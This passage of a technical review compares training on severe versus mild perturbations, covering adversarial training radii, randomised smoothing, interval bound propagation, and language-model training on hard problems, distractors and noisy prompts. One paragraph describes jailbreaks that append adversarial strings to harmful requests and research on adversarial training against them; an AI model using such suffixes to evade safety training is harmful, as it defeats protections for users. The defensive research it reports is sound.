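| MultiGrad | 47.3 (82.3) | 50.0 (75.3) | 0.0 (71.4) |
| ZeroGrad | 47.1 (82.6) | 46.4 (78.1) | 45.6 (75.4) |
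| Free training | 46.0 (78.4) | 32.4 (73.9) | 0.0 (71.6) |
| FGSM with random start | 46.1 (84.1) | 0.0 (65.2) | 0.0 (76.7) |
| One step, checked at several points | 33.0 (89.0) | 27.4 (88.4) | 9.3 (90.5) |

De Jorge and colleagues tested eight methods, one of which, plain FGSM, had already collapsed when trained at 8/255. Of the other seven, three became more robust when trained at 12/255 and four became less robust. When trained at 16/255, none was as robust as when trained at the test radius. Taking clean accuracy into account as well, they conclude that every method does best when the training and test radii match. Subspace training, however, kept improving as the training radius increased to 16/255. Li, Wu and colleagues also attacked their networks at other radii and found that, within limits, a larger training radius improved robustness at all of them, especially the large ones.

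Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, increased the training radius by smaller amounts, using ten-step PGD training and larger networks. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 50.80% after training at 8/255, 51.65% after training at 8.8/255 and 51.81% after training at 9.6/255. With 500,000 additional images, the figures were 58.41%, 58.72% and 58.77%.

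The matched results are averages over ten runs, with a standard deviation of about a quarter of a point. For each larger radius, Gowal and colleagues did two runs and kept the one that did better on validation images, which adds perhaps 0.1 points. The gain of about one point without extra data is too large for this to explain, but the gain of about a third of a point with extra data could be chance. They saw no similar gain with TRADES, a training method that already has a setting for trading clean accuracy against robustness.

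*Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization* (2023) also kept the test radius at 8/255 and trained at 4/255, 8/255 and 12/255. Robustness improved as the training radius grew.

### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from catastrophic overfitting. When FGSM with a random start falls from 46% to 0%, its training attack has stopped working, so the result provides little evidence about training on strong attacks. The result for free training, which reuses each gradient for both the attack and the weight update, probably averages runs that overfit in this way with runs that did not. Its average at 12/255 is 32.4%, with a standard deviation of 22.9 points over three runs. Two runs at about 48.6% and one at zero would give these figures. If so, the two runs that did not overfit did better than matched training.

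The methods that gained at 12/255 each have a way to keep the one-step attack accurate. GradAlign penalises changes in the gradient's direction within the ball, and MultiGrad compares the gradients at several random points. Subspace training limits how far the weights can move towards the distorted solutions on which the attack fails. With these methods, a larger radius does make the attack stronger during training.

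A larger radius may also make up for a weak attack. One gradient step usually finds a less damaging change than ten steps, so one-step training at 12/255 may correspond to thorough training at a somewhat smaller radius. The results of Li, Wu and colleagues fit this explanation. Their one-step method reached 46.1% against AutoAttack when they trained at 16/255, still slightly below the 47.3% of ordinary ten-step PGD training at 8/255. Gowal and colleagues, who already used a ten-step attack, had much less to gain from a larger radius.

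The size of the gain also depends on the attack used in the test. In the subspace experiments, raising the training radius from 8/255 to 16/255 increased accuracy by 3.2 points against PGD but only 1.9 against AutoAttack. Gowal and colleagues report a more extreme case, in which a network trained with another method scored 71.1% against a 20-step PGD attack and 60.6% against their stronger attacks. A gain of one or two points measured only with PGD is therefore weak evidence of better robustness.

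The experiments also differ in how far apart the training and test radii are. Gowal and colleagues raised the training radius by 10 or 20%, the gains in the table mostly come at 1.5 times the test radius, and Cheng and colleagues measured their clearest loss at three times the test radius. These results would all fit a pattern in which robustness rises modestly and then falls as the training radius grows, but the methods and networks differ too much to locate the turning point.

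In theory, the best training radius need not equal the test radius. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) calculates the exact robust accuracy of simple classifiers and finds that the two usually differ. The best training radius depends on the amount of training data relative to the number of input values, and on the norm that limits the attack. In some cases adversarial training even improves accuracy on clean data, where the test radius is zero.

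In every row of the table where robust accuracy rose, clean accuracy fell. GradAlign gained 2.5 points of robust accuracy at 12/255 and lost 8.6 points of clean accuracy. Subspace training at 16/255 had a much better tradeoff, gaining 3.2 points of robust accuracy and losing 3.7 points of clean accuracy.

### Radii too large to learn from scratch

A model can fail to learn anything useful from adversarial training at very large radii. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban, 2020) reports that the training loss on MNIST barely fell once the radius exceeded about 0.35, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Changing the architecture, the optimiser or the attack settings made little difference. Training loss also barely fell on CIFAR-10 at large radii.

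Shaeiri and colleagues solved the problem by starting from a network that already resisted smaller attacks. They took a network trained at the usual radius and trained it for five more epochs at the larger one. Starting from a network trained normally on clean images did not help in the same way. The table gives accuracy in per cent against a 200-step PGD attack.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
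|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 only | 87 | 53 | 18 | 1 |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75 | 56 | 32 | 10 |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33 | 28 | 24 | 16 |

Doubling the training radius raised accuracy at 8/255 by three points but lowered clean accuracy by twelve. Quadrupling it nearly halved accuracy at 8/255, even though the network had started from weights that resisted that attack well. On MNIST, increasing the training radius from 0.3 to 0.4 raised accuracy at 0.3 from 91% to 94% and at 0.4 from 15% to 90%, without reducing accuracy on clean digits. These networks had extra training, so the small gains at the original radius may not come from the larger radius alone.

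Shaeiri and colleagues examined why the starting point matters by measuring the loss along a straight line from the initial weights to the final ones. When training started from random weights, the loss at a large radius no longer fell steadily along this line, so small downhill steps might not reach the good solution. The loss did fall steadily when training started from the robust weights. The loss at the original radius also stayed low along the whole line, which means that training moved among weights that already resisted the smaller attack. The model in this approach trains on the mild data first, and it could not have learned from the severe data without doing so.

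Raising the radius a little in each epoch also worked on MNIST, where it gave 95% accuracy at a radius of 0.3 and 91% at 0.4. On CIFAR-10, the schedules that Shaeiri and colleagues tried led to either poor robust accuracy or overfitting.

Some networks trained at very large radii only appear robust. At a radius of 0.5 on MNIST, an attacker can turn every pixel the same grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Shaeiri and colleagues nevertheless trained a network that scored 80% at this radius against the attack used in training. An attack with more, smaller steps cut this to 30%, and another variant cut it to between 14 and 20%. Multi-step training can overfit to a weak attack much as one-step training does, and a large radius makes this harder to notice. The network trained up to a radius of 0.4 remained robust under the same checks.

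### A separate radius for each image

If a large radius does harm mainly because it is too large for some images, each image could have its own radius. Cheng and colleagues start every image at a radius of zero. Each time the image comes up in training, their method attacks it at a slightly larger radius, up to a fixed maximum. The image keeps the larger radius only if the attack fails. The method also softens the label in proportion to the radius, so the model is trained to be less confident on images that the attack may change a lot.

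In the number-line example, the training radius would stop at about 1.75 for the 20 plus-class examples at 3.5 and could grow much larger for the 80 at 10. The boundary would then not have to misclassify the nearer group.

*Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) uses the same idea and tracks the radii during training. The average radius settled at around 11/255, above the usual 8/255. The radii for some images went far beyond 8/255 while others stayed below it, and the spread grew as training continued. The method improved the balance between clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. These results suggest that 8/255 is too small for many images and too large for others, which may be why moderately increasing the radius for all images helps only a little.

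Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, keep one radius but stop the attack early. Their PGD attack ends when the model gets the image wrong, or a set number of steps later, instead of continuing to the most damaging change it can find. As the model improves, the attack needs more steps to fool it, so training moves from mild changes to severe ones without a schedule. In an experiment with two CIFAR-10 classes, the full attack mixed the classes together in the network's later layers, which made them hard to separate again, while the early-stopped attack left them mostly apart. According to Zhang and colleagues, stopping early allows training at larger radii and gives better clean accuracy at a similar level of robustness.

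Cheng and colleagues report that their method reached 73% accuracy against PGD at 8/255, compared with 58.6% for the best earlier model, with a clean accuracy of 93.5%. The 73% figure may be too high, because PGD can overestimate robustness by ten points or more. In the same year, Gowal and colleagues reached 57.2% against AutoAttack with a much larger network and no extra data. Cheng and colleagues also note that models trained with softened labels tend to do better against PGD than against another standard attack, on which their method scored 71%.

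### Randomised smoothing

A better attack than the one used in the test could lower any of these accuracies. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a given radius can alter the model's answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build such a defence in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. They train a classifier on images with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. To label a new image, they make many noisy copies at the same σ, classify each copy and take the most common label.

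Suppose the winning label gets a share p of the copies, with p above one half. No change to the image shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can then change the winner, where length means straight-line distance and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the change. Moving the image by a distance r towards that boundary lowers the winner's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which reaches one half exactly when r = R.

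More noise therefore gives a larger certified radius, provided the classifier still assigns the same label to enough noisy copies of an image. With 99% of copies labelled the same way at σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.58, while 80% at σ = 1 gives 0.84. But heavy noise also makes more images hard to classify at all. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet photographs that Cohen and colleagues' classifiers labelled correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated value.

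| Noise in training and testing | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 1 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 12 |

The values in each row never fall from right to left, because a certificate for a large radius covers every smaller one, so the floor standard holds by construction. The matching standard fails, because at a radius of 0.5 the classifier with the heaviest noise certifies 38% of the photographs and the one with the lightest noise certifies 49%. The zeros come from the limits of sampling. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, sampling shows with confidence only that p is above about 0.99993, which caps the radius at roughly 3.8σ.

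The method adds the full noise to every image, including clean ones, so the classifier always works at the noise level it was trained on. This puts the degradation argument into practice, but the added noise reduces clean accuracy, which is 23 points lower at σ = 1 than at σ = 0.25 (first column).

A better way of removing the noise reduces that drawback. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) passed each noisy copy through a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise across the full range of severities, and then through an ordinary classifier that needs no training on noise. They certified 71% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5.

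### Training with interval bounds

Interval bound propagation certifies a network without random noise. It replaces each pixel value x with the interval from x − ε to x + ε and calculates, layer by layer, a lower and an upper bound on each unit's value. If the lower bound on the correct class's score is above the upper bound on every other class's score, no attack within ε can succeed. Training on these worst-case scores covers every change of up to ε per pixel, including all the milder ones.

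The intervals are often much too wide. Suppose a pixel can vary from 0.4 to 0.6 and two units both copy its value. Their difference is always zero, but the method treats the units as independent and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. These errors add up over many layers, so the method may be unable to prove that a robust network is robust. Training therefore has to find weights that make the network robust and keep the intervals narrow.

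Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, found that training at a larger radius than the test radius helped. On MNIST, a network trained at 0.4 and tested at 0.3 left only 8.05% of the test digits unverified. A likely reason is that a larger radius penalises wide intervals more heavily, which leaves a margin when the test uses narrower ones. MNIST digits are also nearly black and white, so ink remains distinguishable from background after a change of 0.4. On CIFAR-10, the method verified only about 32% of the test images at 8/255.

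Later work on certified training made the training region smaller instead. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, calculate the intervals for a small box around an adversarial example rather than for the whole ball. The intervals are overestimated less for the smaller box, so training constrains the network less. A slower, more precise method then checks the full ball after training. This improved both clean and certified accuracy. The best training radius for a certified defence therefore depends partly on how loose the bounds are, a problem that does not arise when the shift is fog or sensor noise.

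## Language models: training on hard tasks and testing on easier ones

Questions for a language model can be ordered by difficulty, as fog can by density, so a researcher can train a model on the hardest questions and test it on easier ones. However, a competition geometry problem and a simple arithmetic problem require different knowledge and have different answers, so the hard question is not a corrupted version of the easy one. Experiments on task difficulty therefore bear on strong-to-mild generalisation only by analogy. A few other experiments keep the question the same and alter its wording, which is much closer to adding noise to an image.

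### Training on one level of difficulty at a time

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used the results of thousands of other language models to decide which questions were hard. From a public leaderboard they took the answers of between 4,354 and 5,870 models to each of six collections of questions. These include school science (ARC), school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and mixed reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH). They then fitted a formula from educational testing for the probability that model j answers question i correctly:

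P = 1 / (1 + e^(β_i − θ_j))

Here θ_j is the model's ability and β_i is the question's difficulty. The probability of a correct answer is 50% when the two are equal and 12% when β_i is two units higher than θ_j. Kordi and colleagues sorted the questions in each collection by difficulty and divided them into ten equal groups.

The resulting order often differs from what people find hard. The hardest tenth of ARC, for example, includes a third-grade science question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. The rank correlation between difficulty and the number of solution steps was 0.49 in GSM8K but −0.08 in MATH. If a study ranks questions by human ratings, its "hard" training set may therefore include many questions that are easy for the model. Good results on easy questions would then come partly from training on questions that were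 also easy for the model.

Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned seven Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on questions with correct answers from one difficulty group at a time, then tested them on the other nine. On BBH, the largest model did worse on easy questions after training on the hardest groups than before fine-tuning. Training on ARC had almost no effect. On GSM8K, the Qwen models improved moderately at other difficulty levels, but the Llama models mostly did not. In general, models improved most on groups close in difficulty to the training group, and the gains shrank and eventually became losses as the gap widened.

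Comparing a model with itself before fine-tuning is a version of the gain standard, and the BBH result does not meet it. Some of that loss may be unrelated to difficulty. When Kordi and colleagues trained on the solutions supplied with MATH, every model got worse, so they replaced those solutions with correct ones that the models had written. The form of the answers can evidently make a model worse by itself, but that would not explain why the loss grew with the gap in difficulty. The training groups were also small, with only 117 questions in each tenth of ARC, which may be why training on them had so little effect.

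Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested the opposite direction in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They found that models fine-tuned on easy data often did as well on hard questions as models fine-tuned on hard data.

### Reinforcement learning on hard problems

Reinforcement learning doesn't need worked solutions. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and a program gives a reward of 1 to each correct answer and 0 to the others. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

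advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If a model's answers to a problem are all right or all wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from them. If the model solves the problem with probability p, a group of eight answers includes both right and wrong ones with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This is 99% at p = 0.5, 57% at p = 0.1 and 8% at p = 0.01.

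Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, trained each of three models on the tenth of GSM8K that it failed most often. Accuracy on the whole test set rose by 34 to 39 percentage points, compared with 3 to 15 points after training on the easiest tenth. Pikus and colleagues did not break the results down by difficulty, but such a large gain is unlikely to have come from the hardest test problems alone. The models produced a mix of right and wrong answers in 30 to 40% of training steps on the hard problems and only 4 to 8% on the easy ones, so they had far more to learn from the hard set.

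*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that training only on hard problems, defined as those the model failed in all eight attempts, gave worse results than training on the full range. Accuracy was 65.0% versus 72.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and 15.8% versus 25.4% on Minerva, a set of science problems. Training on easy and medium problems together worked best.

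These results can both be right, because how hard a problem is depends on the model. The hardest grade-school problems were still within reach of the models that Pikus and colleagues trained. According to *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), training on the harder MATH problems improved Qwen-2.5-7B but made Mistral-7B's training collapse. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) reports that moving from medium to moderately harder problems during training helped, but that moving to even harder ones consistently lowered performance.

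Some experiments report results by test difficulty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* used ten training problems from each difficulty level, trained on a single problem in each run, and tested on easy and medium problems from MATH-500. Training on an easy or medium problem usually preserved or improved accuracy. Some hard problems also improved accuracy, but many lowered it sharply, sometimes below that of the untrained model.

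The formula for the advantage may explain this. When only one answer in a group of eight is correct, its advantage is 2.6, but when four are correct, each has an advantage of 1. A rare success therefore has a large influence on training, even if it was luck. In one case, the model answered a geometry problem with a number and no reasoning, and still received the full reward.

In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on MATH problems for 512 steps. The table gives the percentage of test problems the model solved at least once in 128 attempts.

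| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| Easy | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| Hard | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |
| Full range | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |

Training on hard problems did the least harm, but the resulting model barely differed from the original. Nguyen and colleagues then extended the training on hard problems to 2,048 steps. The model solved more and more of the problems that the original model could not solve, but it began to fail some that the original could, and its average accuracy on MATH-500 fell. They saw similar forgetting in a small network trained on MNIST digits, where "hard" meant a digit that had been rare in earlier training. Reinforcement learning on the rare digits steadily increased the loss on the common ones.

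### Distracting sentences and scrambled words

The closest test of strong-to-mild generalisation in a language model uses irrelevant sentences as the shift. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated arithmetic problems about the numbers of shops in different places. In one problem, a campus has three supermarkets, a science park has one more market than that, and the model must find the number of markets. The hard version surrounds these facts with at least a dozen statements about other shops. These statements don't change the answer, just as noise covering a digit doesn't change which digit it is.

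Yang and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 30,000 problems, using a different level of distraction in each run. The table shows the percentage of test problems with up to 15 steps in which the model got every step right.

| Trained on | No distractors | Light | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 67.3 | 67.2 | 66.6 | 60.6 |
| Medium | 69.4 | 68.1 | 66.1 | 63.1 |
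| Hard | 82.3 | 78.4 | 79.2 | 76.3 |
| Mixture of levels | 78.1 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 69.9 |

A model trained without distractors scored 82.0% on problems without them and averaged 35.9% over the three levels of distraction. The severe-only model therefore meets the floor and matching standards at every milder level, and on average it exceeds the gain standard by a wide margin. It also scores 11 to 13 points higher than the matched models.

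One likely reason is that distractors don't remove any of the facts needed to answer the question. The best procedure is to start from the question and trace the quantities it depends on, however many distractors there are. No shortcut works on hard distractors, so a model trained on them has to learn this procedure. Similarly, the best decoding rule for an error-correcting code barely changes with the noise level.

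However, the advantage is suspiciously large. Training on light distraction, which can mean two irrelevant sentences or none, lowered accuracy on undistracted problems by 15 points compared with clean training, so something besides the distractors may have differed between the runs. The generator also limits the total size of each problem, which leaves less room for distractors in long problems, so the hard training set may include some lightly distracted problems.

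*Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (2017) reports a similar result for scrambled spelling. Translation models trained on words with all their letters in random order could still translate text with milder scrambling, such as two swapped letters, but models trained on the milder scrambling could not translate the fully scrambled text.

Translation from Coptic, an ancient Egyptian language, is a counterexample. *Neural Machine Translation for Coptic-French* (2025) tests several levels of training noise against several levels of test noise. For one of its two translation models, training with 10% noise gave the best results on clean and lightly noisy text, 50% was best on moderately noisy text, and 100% was best on the noisiest text. Heavy training noise made the scores fall more slowly as test noise increased, but it also made translations of clean text worse.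 As with corrupted digits, the best training level was close to the test level.

Experiments on noisy prompts for modern chat models cover less of the question. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) altered between 0 and 100% of the instructions in a training set by deleting, shuffling, replacing, inserting or misspelling words. These percentages measure the proportion of noisy data rather than the degree of shift, because most of the alterations affected a quarter of the words whatever the percentage. Llama-3.1-70B scored 78.6% on unaltered questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after training with every instruction altered, compared with 78.1% after clean training. With every test instruction altered, the scores were 72.8% and 71.4% respectively.

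In a separate experiment, Alajrami and colleagues varied the severity by shuffling 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the words in every instruction, but they tested only on unaltered prompts. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 58.0% on GSM8K after training on completely shuffled instructions and 56.0% after training on the originals, with a standard deviation of about two points. Training on completely shuffled instructions therefore did no visible harm to performance on unaltered prompts. The text that each instruction referred to stayed intact, so the model could often work out the task without the instruction. None of these experiments trained a chat model on heavily misspelt prompts and tested it on lightly misspelt ones.

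Such a test would also need a suitable scale for the severity of shifts. Language models read text in chunks called tokens, which are often whole words. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) shows that changing one letter makes the model split the surrounding word into different tokens, which disturbs the input far more than dropping a whole word. A typo that a reader barely notices can therefore be a fairly severe shift for the model.

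Training against attacks gives somewhat better evidence. Some attackers append a string of text to a harmful request to get around a model's safety training. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) reports on five chat models trained against strings of a fixed length, from 5 to 50 tokens, alongside ordinary instructions. The tests used strings of 5 to 120 tokens. Longer strings in training generally made the attacks less successful, including attacks shorter than those in training. For a simplified model, the paper also proves an upper bound on the error with a term proportional to

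M_test² / M_train⁴

where M is the length of the string. Halving the test length cuts this term to a quarter, so the guarantee improves for milder attacks. The paper's main interest is the converse, whether training on short attacks protects against long ones, and it does not isolate the strong-to-mild comparison.

### Different skills or too little to learn from

Hard-to-easy transfer may be weak because easy and hard questions require different skills, or because a model learns little from problems it almost never solves. The second explanation fits reinforcement learning well. In *Off-Context GRPO* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters failed all 64 attempts at 595 of 5,586 intermediate and advanced MATH problems, so ordinary GRPO had no successful attempts to reinforce on those problems. In *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning* (2025), accuracy barely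 changed when training used only extremely hard problems or only extremely easy ones.

The result also depends on the training signal. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* describes rewriting hard problems backwards, so that the model receives the answer and has to find a missing number in the question. Training on the rewritten problems raised the Minerva score from 15.8% to 26.5%, slightly above the score from training on the full set. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), a model that could not solve a hard search task learned it once the training set also included easier versions. Similarly, image classifiers that learned nothing from very large attacks needed to start from a network that resisted smaller ones.

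Too little reward cannot explain the results of Kordi and colleagues, because their models saw a correct answer to every question. A bare answer may still teach a model little about how to reach it, but the steady decline as the gap in difficulty grows fits better with the idea that easy and hard questions require different skills. There is also some evidence for this inside models. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* identifies 35 internal features linked to reasoning that grew stronger only with reinforcement learning on hard problems, compared with 5 for easy problems and 4 for medium ones. Training on hard problems also often weakened existing reasoning features, which would help explain the forgetting that Nguyen and colleagues observed.

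*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) comes closest to separating the two explanations. In its method, a teacher model gives its own probability for each word a student model writes, so the student gets feedback even when its answer is wrong. Students trained on very hard mathematics improved substantially, as did students trained on grade-school problems, and the two groups' average scores differed by less than two points. Lack of feedback therefore seems to cause much of the trouble with hard problems in reinforcement learning. But both groups generally did worse than students trained on a more varied mixture, so better feedback did not make up for the missing levels of difficulty.
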